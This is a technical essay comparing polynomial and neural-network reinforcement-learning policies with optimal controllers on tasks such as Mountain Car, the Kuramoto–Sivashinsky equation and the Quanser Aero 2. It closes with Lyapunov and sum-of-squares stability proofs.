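Before 2026, researchers could compare learned policies with good solutions, but those solutions were numerical. Chowdhury, Mantooth and Sethi-Olowin (2022) tried three methods in *Reinforcement Learning vs Optimal Control on the Mountain Car Problem*, from a summer project at Emory University. The first used gradient descent on a known model to find the best sequence of pushes from one starting point. The second was actor-critic reinforcement learning. The third used the HJB equation and the model to train a network to approximate the value function.

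Their cost function has an effort term of 0.01u² instead of the benchmark's 0.1u², and its penalty for missing the flag is just the remaining distance. The costs were 0.168 for gradient descent, 0.237 for the HJB network and 0.740 for reinforcement learning. If all three cars reached the flag, these costs were entirely effort and would be 1.7, 2.4 and 7.4 points on the benchmark's scale. In that case, the reinforcement-learning policy used about as much effort as the crude full-throttle rule. Doing nothing from x = −0.5 has a cost of roughly 0.95 under this function, so the reinforcement-learning policy's cost was closer to that of doing nothing than to gradient descent's.

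Mantooth, Chowdhury and Sethi-Olowin also report in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control Methods* that the learned car took an extra swing backwards and needed thousands of episodes to reach the goal. Small changes to the problem cut the success rate from 70% to almost nothing. The best sequence of pushes is a list of actions over time, so it may fail from another starting position. Because it is also only a local optimum, the gap of 0.572 between 0.740 and 0.168 is a lower bound on the regret of the run shown, and the size of the underestimate is unknown.

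### What Huber and colleagues found

Huber and colleagues designed their Chebyshev policies after studying the optimal control. ICML's *Oral 2E Reinforcement Learning* lists the work as a July 2026 oral presentation.

Huber and colleagues used three training algorithms and report that Chebyshev policies improved on neural networks with all three. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, makes the actions of high-return runs more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does much the same but limits how far one update can change the policy. Augmented random search (ARS), which Mania, Guy and Recht introduced, perturbs the coefficients at random and moves them towards the perturbations that did better.

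In the main result, the polynomials reduced regret by a factor of 4.18 with 277 times fewer parameters. An earlier abstract gives the same reduction in regret but 268 times fewer parameters. In July 2026, FH Salzburg instead gave a factor of six, possibly because it used a different baseline or way of averaging. The figure in the paper's own abstract is the better one to quote.

Suppose that a network returns 94.6 and the optimum is 99.6, so its regret is 5.0. A policy with 4.18 times less regret would have a regret of 1.2 and a return of 98.4. Its return would be only 4% higher, although it would remove three quarters of the avoidable loss. Someone who saw only the returns might well judge both policies nearly perfect.

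A common network for such tasks has two hidden layers of 64 units. With two inputs and one output, it has 4,417 weights and biases. A policy with 277 times fewer parameters would have about 16 coefficients, as many as a polynomial with terms up to the third power in each of position and velocity. Such a polynomial is short enough to print in full, though readers would still have to undo the scaling of the inputs to interpret it.

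*Chebyshev Policies for Low-Dimensional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), FH Salzburg's announcement of a talk by Huber, makes the broader claim that the polynomials did better than every neural policy on every task the group evaluated. Huber's group has also applied for a patent with the automation companies ABB and B&R on energy-optimal control of servo motors. Moving a motor to a set position with as little energy as possible resembles the Mountain Car problem.

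### The pendulum and the real machine

The other tasks include Pendulum (a torque-limited swing-up like the one Han and Yang studied) and the Quanser Aero 2, both simulated and physical.

The Aero 2 is a laboratory device with two rotors on a beam. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Experiment Design in Parameter Identification of Mechatronic Systems* (2026) describes it in a set-up where the beam can only pitch up and down like a seesaw. One voltage between −24 and 24 drives one rotor, and the opposite voltage drives the other. With Θ for the pitch angle, the motion follows

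JΘ̈ = (F₁ − F₂)l − DΘ̇ − mgd sin Θ

where J is the beam's resistance to rotation, F₁ and F₂ are the thrusts of the rotors, l is their distance from the pivot and D is friction. The last term is gravity, and the manufacturer limits the pitch to 45 degrees either way. On this machine too, Huber and colleagues found that Chebyshev policies performed better than networks.

The improvement on the physical device is good evidence that the polynomial's advantage is not an artefact of one simulator. A polynomial tuned in a simulator might depend on conditions that a real machine lacks, such as exact measurements or a motor that responds instantly.

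Results on the real Aero 2 are weaker evidence about optimality because there is no derived optimum for that system. We can use them to rank the policies, but not to tell how much better any policy could be. The factor of 4.18 must refer to Mountain Car, since calculating it requires a known optimum.

The tasks are also more alike than their names suggest. In Mountain Car, Pendulum and the Aero 2's pitch axis, the acceleration includes a sine-shaped gravity term and depends on a single action, and there are only a few measurements. The paper's title rightly limits its claim to "low-dimensional control tasks". FH Salzburg reports that the group now wants to combine the polynomials with neural networks for harder problems such as humanoid robots, where a full polynomial would have far too many terms.

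### Regret, and reasons for it

In most benchmarks, researchers can only rank algorithms against each other. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues point out in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) that such a ranking cannot show whether the winner is close to optimal or whether all the competitors are poor. When the optimum is known, researchers can compute the regret and also compare the learned actions with the optimal ones state by state. On Mountain Car, they can plot the optimal push and the learned push as two surfaces over the plane of position and velocity. Where the surfaces differ, they can check whether real runs ever pass through those states.

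Ouerdane and colleagues get known optima in the opposite way from Huber's group. They choose a value function V and a policy first, then construct a system and a cost for which both are optimal. With one state, their recipe takes two further functions, G and H, and gives

dx/dt = ¼G²V′ − H + Gu, with running cost HV′ + u² and optimal policy u = −½GV′

Choosing V = x², G = 1 and H = x/2 gives dx/dt = u with cost x² + u². The optimal policy is u = −x, which matches the gain of 1 from the Riccati equation. The method can produce any number of test problems, although none of them is a task that people already use. Solving an existing benchmark is harder, but it lets researchers reassess results on a task they already know.

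Ouerdane and colleagues also warn that the simulator's time step can shift the optimum, as it did in the scalar linear example. On Mountain Car the effect should be small, because a swing lasts more than 70 steps, but it could still matter for a policy whose regret is a few hundredths of a point.

Measuring regret does not identify its cause, but a lack of network capacity cannot explain most of a large gap. Two ReLU units are enough to reproduce u = 10v exactly, as they were for the frictionless cart's linear policy. A network that returns 94 could have returned about 98 from most starting points, so something in the training must have prevented it.

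*Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2018) notes that the penalty for effort creates local maxima around policies that leave the car standing still. Early in training, an agent that pushes without reaching the flag only loses points, so pushing less raises its score. Gym includes a similar warning.

Discounting, which also changed the optimum in the linear problems, may be another reason. With a discount factor of 0.99, 100 points after 80 steps are worth about 45 at the start, and 100 points after 900 steps are worth about 0.01. A program that maximizes the discounted return should therefore reach the goal sooner and use far more effort than the undiscounted optimum.

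Exploration noise matters too, because the optimal pushes are small. If a policy adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each push, the noise alone adds a penalty of about one point over 999 steps, nearly three times the total penalty of the best run. A fair comparison requires switching the noise off for testing, or at least treating both kinds of policy alike.

The polynomials did better under the same algorithms, so the form of the policy evidently affects how well training works. But a Chebyshev policy has far fewer parameters than a network, varies smoothly and uses basis functions that stay within a fixed range. Training a tiny network, a linear policy and a polynomial in plain powers on the same task would help to separate the effects of these differences. The linear policy would be the most interesting because u = 10v comes so close to the optimum.

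### Other hills and other costs

A derived optimum holds for one terrain and one cost function. *Adaptive Variants of Optimal Feedback Policies* (2021) computed optimal policies for a modified Mountain Car on several slopes using value iteration, which updates a table of values until it settles. The policies differed significantly between slopes. A policy that kept learning the terrain while it drove had nearly the same cost as the true optimum. The formula u = v/(C + pt/2) has the same form on every slope, but C and the number of swings vary, so a gain copied from one valley to another could easily fall below the minimum needed to reach the flag.

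Changing the cost has an even larger effect. Gym notes that most earlier work on Mountain Car sought the fastest run, which favours pushing at full strength one way and then the other. Dymos' *The Mountain Car Problem*, a worked example for an optimal-control program, solves a minimum-time version with a weaker engine (0.001) and the flag at 0.5. The car starts at −0.5, runs right to about −0.40, then left to about −0.93, and reaches the flag after 102.5 units of time. The push jumps abruptly during the run, and the documentation warns against describing it by a single polynomial in time.

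With the benchmark's engine, the full-throttle rule takes about 80 steps, while the lowest-effort run takes nearly 999. The full-throttle rule uses about twenty times as much effort as that run, but a polynomial that matched the effort optimum perfectly would take more than twelve times as long as this crude rule.

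## Simulations and machines without an exact optimum

Mountain Car has only two state variables and one action, yet finding its optimum took new research in 2026. Nobody has derived an optimum for the chaotic equations and laboratory machines used to test other learned formulas. Researchers instead compare those formulas with other controllers, so how much a good result means depends on how good those controllers are.

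### A sparse polynomial for a chaotic equation

The most detailed example with polynomials is Botteghi and Fasel's work on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The state is a curve y(x) on a ring 22 units long, which their simulator stores as 64 numbers. Without control, the curve ripples chaotically. The controller must flatten it using eight actuators, each of which pushes up or down on a short stretch of the ring. The parameter μ sets the strength of a steady force, μ cos(4πx/22), that disturbs the curve. Control starts after 100 seconds and lasts for 200, with new actions every 0.2 seconds. The penalty at each step is the mean square of y plus 0.1 times the mean square of the actions.

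Botteghi and Fasel trained the policy with TD3 (twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic algorithm. If a critic overestimates the value of an action, the policy learns to favour it, so TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions for learning.

The obvious way to shorten a full cubic policy, with its 1,760 coefficients, is to penalize the number of nonzero coefficients, called the *L0 norm*. But that number changes in jumps, and gradient methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Botteghi and Fasel therefore multiply each coefficient by a gate between 0 and 1. During training, the gate's value is random:

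z = min(1, max(0, d))

where d comes from an adjustable probability distribution. Whenever d is negative, the gate is exactly zero and the term disappears. The probability that a gate is open does change smoothly with the settings of the distribution, so the training objective can include it:

loss = −(predicted return) + λ × (sum of the probabilities that the gates are open)

with λ = 0.0005. After training, each gate gets a fixed value, and every term whose gate is zero drops out of the formula.

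The older alternative, the *L1 penalty*, is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Suppose that the best value of a coefficient is 0.618 and that an error of e adds e²/2 to the loss. An L1 penalty with weight 0.1 moves the coefficient to 0.518. An L0 penalty of 0.1 per term leaves it at 0.618, because dropping the term would add 0.19 to the loss, which is more than the penalty it would remove. If the best value is 0.3, L1 gives 0.2, while L0 removes the term, because dropping it adds only 0.045. L1 therefore shrinks the coefficients it keeps, which would distort a comparison with a known gain. Its effect also depends on the units of measurement.

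### Results at unseen parameter values

Botteghi and Fasel compared the L0 polynomial with an L1 polynomial and two network policies, one of which did not receive μ. They trained the policies on nine values of μ between −0.2 and 0.2 and tested them on new values drawn between −0.25 and 0.25, in some tests with noise added to the sensor readings. The L0 polynomial had the highest reward averaged over four training runs, with and without noise.

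They also show two individual cases. At μ = 0.121, inside the training range, the L0 polynomial did better than the other three. At μ = 0.225, outside the range, the two polynomials did about equally well and far better than the networks. Polynomials can behave badly outside their training range, but 0.225 is only 0.025 beyond the largest training value, too short a distance for a cubic to change much.

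The same pattern held for a second equation, which describes a quantity that drifts, spreads and grows. The policy for this equation has 11 inputs, so a full cubic has 2,912 coefficients. In the test outside the training range, the drift and growth rates were more than 50% above the largest values used in training, so this test was harder than the one with μ = 0.225.

Botteghi and Fasel credit sparsity for the improvement, but their experiments don't isolate its effect, because the polynomials also differ from the networks in other ways. For example, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, a common size for TD3, has about 70,000 parameters for this problem, 40 times as many as the polynomial. Testing a polynomial without a sparsity penalty and a network with one would have helped to separate the causes. Botteghi and Fasel also call their formulas "optimal", although they didn't compute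 an optimum for either equation.

### Checking a formula against the physics

The second formula that they print is for the eighth actuator:

a₈ = tanh(0.234 + 1.101m₅ − 1.853m₇ − 2.659m₈ − 6.481m₈³ − 2.993m₈μ² − 0.567μ³)

Like the fourth actuator, this one counteracts its own sensor's reading. The cubic term makes the response much stronger for large readings.

We can tell that the constant is a flaw without knowing the full optimum. When μ is zero and the curve is flat, the best action is to do nothing, because the cost is zero and stays zero. This formula instead makes the actuator push at 23% of its strength, so the policy cannot hold the flat curve it is supposed to produce.

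The physics also determines roughly how the actions should depend on μ. To keep the curve flat, the actuators have to cancel the force μ cos(4πx/22). By a rough calculation, an actuator has to push with about 4μ at a peak of the cosine, about −4μ at a trough, and not at all at a zero. At μ = 0.25, the actuators at the peaks and troughs have to push at full strength. A good policy should therefore have a plain μ term in some of its eight formulas, but the two printed formulas, for the fourth and eighth actuators, have none. If the first of the eight equally spaced actuators is at x = 0, the fourth and eighth are at zeros of the cosine and don't need the term. If the first is at x = 22/8, they are at peaks and do need it.

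The coefficient −2.659 appears in both printed formulas, multiplying m₈μ in one and m₈ in the other. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the formulas are worth checking against the trained policy before reuse.

### Stronger competitors

Two years later, Botteghi and Fasel used their polynomial policy as one of the baselines in *HypEMBER* (July 2026), written with two colleagues. This time the polynomials had degree 2, which gives 440 coefficients for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. In a second task, the policy had to steer a particle to a random target through two swirling currents whose boundary moves back and forth. That policy has five inputs and two actions, so a full quadratic has only 42 coefficients. The table gives the average training rewards and their spread.

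| Method | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Particle in a current |
|---|---|---|
| HypeRL | −70.4 ± 6.2 | −34.2 ± 1.3 |
| HypEMBER | −82.9 ± 8.4 | −28.6 ± 5.5 |
| SUNRISE | −143.0 ± 77.9 | −49.3 ± 7.4 |
| Sparse polynomial | −186.4 ± 66.8 | −69.0 ± 2.2 |
| Plain TD3 network | −207.9 ± 48.5 | −76.5 ± 5.5 |

HypeRL uses one network to compute the weights of another from the state and the physical parameters. SUNRISE trains five policies and five critics together, and HypEMBER combines the two ideas. The polynomial again did better than the plain network, although on the first task the difference was much smaller than the spread. Both were far behind the best methods. In 2024 the polynomial had the highest reward of the four policies tested, but that ranking depended partly on which policies were included.

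The new results don't show that cubic polynomials would have done as badly as quadratic ones. The two formulas printed in 2024 contain five third-degree terms, which a quadratic policy cannot include. The methods also trained their critics differently. HypeRL and HypEMBER, the two best methods on both tasks, used the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than the squared error used by the other three.

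*Reinforcement Learning for Control of Partial Differential Equations*, an October 2026 review by Botteghi, Tomasetto and Manzoni, shows how much such details matter. They trained two versions of TD3 with network policies on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, one from a widely used software library and one of their own with the Huber loss. With μ fixed at zero, the library version was unstable, while their own performed about as well as two other standard algorithms. With varying μ, the library version's best run scored −130 in testing, and their own version's best run scored −108. A polynomial that beats a TD3 network may therefore have beaten only a weak implementation of TD3. Botteghi and colleagues also describe 5 to 20 training runs per method as standard practice, and the 2024 comparison had four.

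*HypEMBER* found that errors of up to 40% in μ hardly affected the polynomial policy on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The reason was visible in the polynomial's coefficients. Those on μ were close to zero, so the policy barely used it. Such a policy cannot cancel the constant force in advance. It can respond only after the force has bent the curve and the sensors register the change, and some deviation remains for as long as the force acts. This is probably one reason for its low reward. On the particle task, the polynomial tolerated sensor noise of up to 20% with little loss, while the plain network's performance fell once noise reached 5%.

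### What can stand in for the optimum

Botteghi and colleagues describe two standard ways to compute a good solution numerically when there is no formula for the optimum. The *adjoint method* simulates a run with trial actions, then works backwards from the end to calculate how a small change in each state would alter the total cost. These sensitivities, which are the same kind used in Pontryagin's principle, show how to improve every action at once, and the calculation repeats until the cost stops falling. *Model predictive control* (MPC) optimizes the actions over a short stretch of the future, applies only the first, and repeats the optimization from the new state.

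For one run of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky problem, the adjoint method would have to find 8,000 numbers, eight for each of 1,000 control steps. The resulting list of actions would be for one starting curve and one value of μ. As with the numerical solutions for Mountain Car, comparing the polynomial with this solution would give only a lower bound on the polynomial's regret. Botteghi and colleagues also note that sensitivities calculated over long runs tend to vanish or explode, and that using shorter stretches makes the solution short-sighted.

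The comparison would also be unfair to the polynomial because a numerical optimizer uses all 64 numbers that describe the curve, while the polynomial has only eight sensor readings. Part of the gap would come from this missing information, and no policy with those sensors could avoid it.

For linear systems, theory can give the optimal controller even when some information is missing. *Discovering Dynamic Symbolic Policies with Genetic Programming* (de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven, 2024) includes such a test problem, a randomly disturbed mass on a spring with noisy readings of the position and none of the velocity. The optimal controller estimates the velocity from past readings and then applies a linear gain to the estimates. The paper's learned policies are small systems of differential equations, which gives them the memory to do something similar. For its two nonlinear problems, a two-link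 arm and a chemical reactor, the paper has no exact optimum for comparison. It calls a formula high-performing if the formula does about as well as a neural network trained with the same budget, so the standard depends on how good the network is.

### The best plan for the wrong model

A numerical optimum is optimal for the model used to compute it, but not necessarily for the real system. A 2020 experiment by Hein and colleagues is an early and clear example of how much this can matter. They gave eight methods the same 10,000 recorded steps of a pole balancing on a cart. None of the methods could interact with the benchmark simulator, which stood in for the real system. Most of them used a small neural network, trained on the recorded steps, to predict how the cart and pole would move. The researchers then measured each policy's penalty on both this learned model and the simulator.

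| Method | Learned model | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic regulator | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| Hand-tuned PID controller | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Algebraic formulas | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| Fuzzy rules, all inputs | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Fuzzy rules, selected inputs | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| Neural network policy | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Learned action values | 2.71 | 5.4 |
| Planning each action on the model | 1.25 | 4.20 |

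The last method searches for the best sequence of pushes on the learned model, applies the first push and plans again, as MPC does. It comes closest to an optimum for the model, and its penalty on the model was by far the lowest. On the benchmark, its penalty was more than three times as high and well above that of the simple formulas. A search that can choose every push separately is likely to find sequences that look good only because the model is wrong. A fixed rule with a few coefficients has less freedom to exploit such errors. The neural network policy transferred to the benchmark nearly as well as the formulas, so a policy doesn't have to be a readable formula to avoid this problem.

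If Hein and colleagues had used the planner's penalty of 1.25 as the known optimum, the learned linear formula, with a penalty of 2.00 on the model, would have had a regret of 0.75. On the benchmark, however, the formula did better than the planner by 1.47.

The algebraic formulas came from genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas, recombines parts of the better ones and discards the rest. It returns the best formula found at each level of complexity. More complex formulas did only slightly better on the benchmark, where the best ones averaged 2.71 and the linear formula scored 2.73.

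The two classical designs are weaker baselines than they may appear. A PID controller adds terms for the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Hein and colleagues set the weights of these terms with the Ziegler–Nichols rules, a 1940s method that starts by finding the gain at which the system oscillates steadily. The linear-quadratic regulator was not the best linear controller for the benchmark, because the learned rule is linear in the same four variables and had a lower penalty. A more thorough search over the regulator's gains might have found a controller that matched the learned rule.

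Hein and colleagues also tried the method on a physical cart and pole with cheap, noisy sensors. A person drove the cart with a game pad to produce about 17,000 steps of data. Because the sensors do not measure speeds directly, the policy could use the last ten time steps of every quantity, 50 inputs in all. One formula that balanced the pole is

u = 25θₜ − θₜ₋₉/(0.65 + θ̇ₜ₋₈) + ρₜ₋₇ + ρ̇ₜ₋₁

where θ is the pole's angle, ρ is the cart's position, dots mark speeds, and the subscripts count time steps. When the pole is moving slowly, the fraction is close to 1.5θₜ₋₉. The first two terms then amount to 23.5θₜ + 1.5(θₜ − θₜ₋₉). The last part responds to how far the pole has moved over nine steps, so it acts as a crude speed measurement and damps the motion.

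The formula isn't a polynomial, because it divides by a variable. If the pole's speed eight steps earlier was −0.65, the denominator is zero and the formula has no value. Near that speed the fraction is huge, and its sign flips as the speed passes −0.65. A polynomial, by contrast, has a finite value at every finite state. The trial shows that the method can produce a working controller from a person's clumsy driving, but Hein and colleagues report neither the controller's penalty nor a second controller on the same machine, so its quality is unknown.

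### Three controllers on a two-rotor machine

*Comparison of Model Predictive Control and Proximal Policy Optimization* (Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues, 2024) compares a neural-network policy trained with PPO with two classical designs, an MPC controller and a linear-quadratic regulator with an extra state for the accumulated error. All three ran on the physical Quanser Aero 2, the two-rotor beam on which Huber's group later tested Chebyshev polynomials. They had to follow a target angle that jumped every ten seconds during an 80-second run. Schäfer and colleagues also measured the response to single jumps of 5 to 40 degrees.

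| Measure | Regulator | MPC | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from target, 80-second run | 2.91° | 3.72° | 3.16° |
| Average final error after a jump | 0.10° | 0.21° | 0.46° |
| Average overshoot | 3.5% | 4.3% | 28.4% |
| Average rise time | 0.95 s | 1.20 s | 0.53 s |

The network was fastest but overshot the most. Its reward counted only the distance from the target, with no separate penalty for overshooting or motor use. The regulator minimized a quadratic cost with a heavy weight on accumulated error. MPC used different weights and planned 1.2 seconds ahead. It updated its action every 20 milliseconds, compared with every 2 milliseconds for the regulator and every 100 for the network. None of the controllers minimized all four measures.

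The regulator did better than the network on average distance, even though the network had trained for a million steps in simulation and another 500,000 on the machine, which took 15 hours. Schäfer and colleagues did not tune the network's training settings. Huber's group found that a polynomial beats PPO networks on this machine, but the polynomial may not beat a well-tuned regulator.

The regulator's gains are exactly optimal for a simplified model in which thrust is proportional to voltage. At low voltages, the real rotors produce much less thrust than that. The scalar system xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, whose optimal gain is 0.618, shows the effect of such an error. If the real actuator delivers only half of each push, the machine follows xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.5uₜ. The optimal gain is then 0.781, and using 0.618 gives a cost 3% above the minimum. A program that learned the gain 0.781 on the machine would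 be exactly right, but when evaluated on the model, its gain would be 26% too high and its cost 4.5% above the optimum.

Model error also makes any estimate of the best possible performance uncertain. By a rough calculation with the fitted model, a controller that always used full voltage, alternating direction, would have an average distance of a little over 2 degrees in the 80-second run. That would put the regulator within about 0.8 degrees of the best possible result. But Schäfer and colleagues fitted the model with test voltages of up to 7.5 volts, and full voltage is 24. The calculation uses the model outside the range they tested, so the true limit could easily be different.

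In a final test, they shifted weights on the beam so that it no longer balanced level. The regulator and MPC still reached the target with little error, but the network did not. Extra training on the unbalanced beam alone would not give a policy of this kind that works for both balances. The network computes the voltage from the current angle, the last change in angle and the distance from the target. When the beam is at rest on a given target, the network therefore always produces the same voltage, but the two balances require different voltages. The same is true of a polynomial with these inputs. The regulator can adjust because its accumulated-error term keeps growing until the beam is on target. Including the accumulated error as an input to a polynomial would add only a few terms.

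### Polynomials over actions

In *MePoly* (February 2026), the variables of the polynomial are the actions, not the state. For a single action a between −1 and 1, the probability density is proportional to

exp(λ₁a + λ₂a² + λ₃a³ + λ₄a⁴)

With λ₂ = 12, λ₄ = −12 and the other two coefficients at zero, the density peaks at about ±0.71, where it is 20 times its value at zero.

These coefficients show what the policy will probably do in one particular state. A neural network computes new coefficients for each state, so the rule that connects state and action, which is what one would compare with an optimal controller, is inside the network. Printing the polynomial therefore reveals much less than printing one of Botteghi and Fasel's formulas.

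In simple cases, one can still recover a gain. With only the first two coefficients and a negative λ₂, the density is a bell curve, cut off at the limits, with its peak at −λ₁/(2λ₂). For the scalar linear problem with discount 0.9, the best such policy has its peak at −0.588x. To test a trained policy, one could evaluate the network at many states, plot −λ₁/(2λ₂) against x and check for a straight line with slope −0.588. This would check the network's outputs, and would work just as well for an ordinary network policy.

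One of the paper's tests does have an exact answer. The program chooses a point a in a square, and the reward r(a) is highest on a curve shaped like a figure eight. With a bonus of weight α for variety, the optimal density is proportional to exp(r(a)/α). Samples from the learned policy fell closer to the curve as the polynomial's degree rose. Legendre polynomials, which are similar to Chebyshev polynomials, gave sharper results than plain powers.

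In four simulated robot tasks, the policy learned from demonstrations and had no exact optimum to match. *MePoly* was instead compared with Diffusion Policy, a leading method that builds an action by removing noise in steps. Each system had 12 million parameters. *MePoly* succeeded more often at pushing a cube (90% against 86%) and stacking cubes (45% against 41%), but less often at picking up a cube (95% against 99%) and pushing a T-shaped block (28% against 30%). In these tasks the polynomial describes three abstract numbers, which another network turns into a sequence of robot movements, so its coefficients don't refer to physical actions.

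The method also needs far more computation as the number of actions grows, because the program turns the exponential into a probability by summing it over a grid of possible actions. With 50 points per action, three actions require 125,000 points, and the eight actuators of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky problem would require 39 trillion.

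## What can be proved about the closed loop

In the scalar problem dx/dt = x³ + u, the policy u = −x, which has the Riccati gain, drives the state to zero only from initial states between −1 and 1. The fitted policy u = −0.55x − 1.88x³ does so from every initial state, although none of its coefficients match those in the optimal controller's power series. Both convergence results can be proved briefly without using the optimal controller, so similar proofs are available for systems whose optimal controller is unknown.

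### A quantity that can only fall

The usual tool is a *Lyapunov function*, which goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 doctoral dissertation. This function, V, gives each state a number, like an energy, that falls as the closed loop runs. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) gives the conditions for the closed loop to settle at the target from every starting state: V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, it grows without limit as the distance from the target does, and its rate of change V̇ is negative at every state except the target. The chain rule gives V̇ from the equations of motion, so there is no need to solve them.

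Take V = x². Under the fitted policy the closed loop is dx/dt = −0.55x − 0.88x³, so

V̇ = −1.1x² − 1.76x⁴

which is negative everywhere except at zero, and the proof is complete. Under u = −x the closed loop is dx/dt = x³ − x, and V̇ = 2x⁴ − 2x² is negative only between −1 and 1. The proof then has to stay inside a set of the form V ≤ r. A run that starts in such a set cannot leave it, because it would have to raise V to do so.

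For mechanical systems, the energy often suggests a good V. The cubic policy for the cart on its track was u = −0.8x − 1.2v + 0.1x³ − 0.3v³. Its position terms act like a spring, so a natural choice is the energy of that spring plus the cart's kinetic energy:

V = 0.4x² − 0.025x⁴ + ½v²

If the policy responds continuously, the position terms cancel and V̇ = −1.2v² − 0.3v⁴, so the energy V falls whenever the cart moves. Within 2.83 metres of the mark, the cart can stay at rest only on the mark. The spring energy peaks at 1.6 at that distance. The cart therefore settles on the mark from any start within 2.83 metres with V below 1.6, including a start on the mark at 1.7 metres per second.

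This proof still holds when the push is clipped. The position terms never exceed 0.87 in that range, so whenever the limit of 1 takes effect, the push acts against the motion and outweighs the position terms. The proof assumes continuous control, so it doesn't cover a computer that takes a reading every two seconds. With such a computer, even the linear policy made small swings grow.

### From an inequality to a sum of squares

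With more variables, nobody can check the sign of V̇ by eye, and checking it by computer is also hard. Deciding whether a general polynomial of degree 4 is ever negative is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which most computer scientists think no fast method exists. We can instead check whether the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is a stronger condition but easier to test, and which guarantees that the polynomial is never negative.

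For dx/dt = x³ − x, the method has four steps.

1. Choose V = x².
2. State the inequality to prove: −V̇ ≥ 0 wherever V ≤ r.
3. Choose a multiplier s, itself a sum of squares, and require −V̇ − s(r − V) to be a sum of squares. Inside the set, s(r − V) is not negative, so −V̇ cannot be negative there either.
4. Try s = 2x². The expression becomes 2x² − 2x⁴ − 2x²(r − x²) = 2x²(1 − r).

The remainder is a square as long as r is at most 1. For any r below 1, V falls at a rate of at least 2x²(1 − r), so the loop settles from every start between −1 and 1. At r = 1 the set includes the points ±1, where the state does not move. No other multiplier could extend the proof beyond 1, because V rises there. In this example the certificate covers the whole *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the loop settles.

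A computer can do the fourth step. It lists building blocks z, such as x and x², and looks for a symmetric matrix G with

p = zᵀGz

where G is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that zᵀGz is never negative whatever numbers replace z. For p = 2x² − 2x³ + x⁴, the matrix has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), which gives p = x² + (x − x²)². Matching the coefficients of p yields linear equations for the entries of G. An optimization problem with linear equations and a positive semidefinite matrix is a *semidefinite program*, and efficient solvers exist for these.

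The coefficients of V can also be unknowns, since V̇ depends on them linearly. If V and the multiplier are both unknown, their product is not linear in the unknowns, so a common approach is to fix one, solve for the other and then swap, increasing r where possible. Solvers round their numbers, so a strict proof needs a final check in exact arithmetic.

Ahmadi and Parrilo try this on a system with two variables in which every term has degree 7. The solver finds no V of degree 2, 4 or 6, but it finds one of degree 8. A typical trajectory stretches out in eight directions as it spirals in, so a simpler V would be hard to fit to it. For a system of this kind, the failures show that no V of degree 6 or lower exists, because every nonnegative polynomial in two variables with terms of equal degree is a sum of squares.

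With more variables, a failed search proves much less, and it is not evidence that a policy is unstable. David Hilbert showed in 1888 that some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, and Ahmadi and Parrilo construct a stable system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function, although the search cannot find one of the same degree.

The matrix G also grows quickly. For a system of n variables whose terms all have degree 3, and a V of degree 2d, G has C(n + d, d + 1) rows. With 129 variables, the number in Corbin and Kramer's phase-separation model, G has 8,385 rows for a quadratic V and 366,145 for a quartic one.

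### Bounding regret without the optimum

Similar inequalities can limit a policy's regret even if nobody has solved the HJB equation. Take u = −x − x³, the cubic policy from Al'brekht's series, under which the closed loop is dx/dt = −x. The polynomial

W = x²/2 + x⁴/4 + x⁶/12

falls at exactly the rate at which the cost builds up, so the total cost from x = 1 is W(1) = 0.833.

A lower bound has to hold for every possible policy. It needs a function L, zero at the target, that can never fall faster than the cost builds up:

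L′(x³ + u) + ½(x² + u²) ≥ 0 for every push u

The slope L′ = x + x³ + cx⁵ with c = √2 − 1 passes this test between −1 and 1. The worst case is u = −L′, which makes the left-hand side ½c²x⁶(1 − x⁴), and this is nonnegative in that range. A run that leaves the range has to return through 1 or −1, where L has the same value, so the bound covers it too. This gives L(1) = 0.819. The regret of the cubic policy from x = 1 is therefore at most 0.015, less than 2% of the optimal cost. The true regret is about 0.009.

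### Stable loops without a polynomial certificate

Some closed loops settle from everywhere but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published a very simple example in 2011:

dx/dt = −x + xy,  dy/dt = −y

One can read the closed loop as dx/dt = xy + u under the policy u = −x. The variable y decays on its own, and x shrinks once y falls below 1. Until then, x can grow large. From x = 1 and y = 10, it reaches about 810 before falling.

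Ahmadi and El Khadir use the exact solution of these equations in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) to show that V cannot be a polynomial. A trajectory that starts at x = 1 and y = k reaches x = eᵏ⁻¹/k by the time y has fallen to 1. V would have to be lower at this second point than at the first. But if V is a polynomial, its value grows like a power of k at the first point and exponentially at the second, so the requirement fails for large k. The function log(1 + x²) + y² does work, because the logarithm grows slowly enough.

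This obstacle arises only when the proof has to cover arbitrarily distant states. Near the target the linear terms dominate, and *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) points out that the example has a quadratic Lyapunov function there. Ahmadi and Parrilo also cite Peet's theorem that if a polynomial system settles exponentially fast, it has a polynomial Lyapunov function on any bounded region. The 2011 example is therefore little cause for concern for a cart on a track of finite length.

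Other examples have no polynomial certificate even close to the target. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, give one with two variables in which every term has degree 3. With r for the distance from the target and θ for the direction, it is

dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5cos 2θ),  dθ/dt = r²

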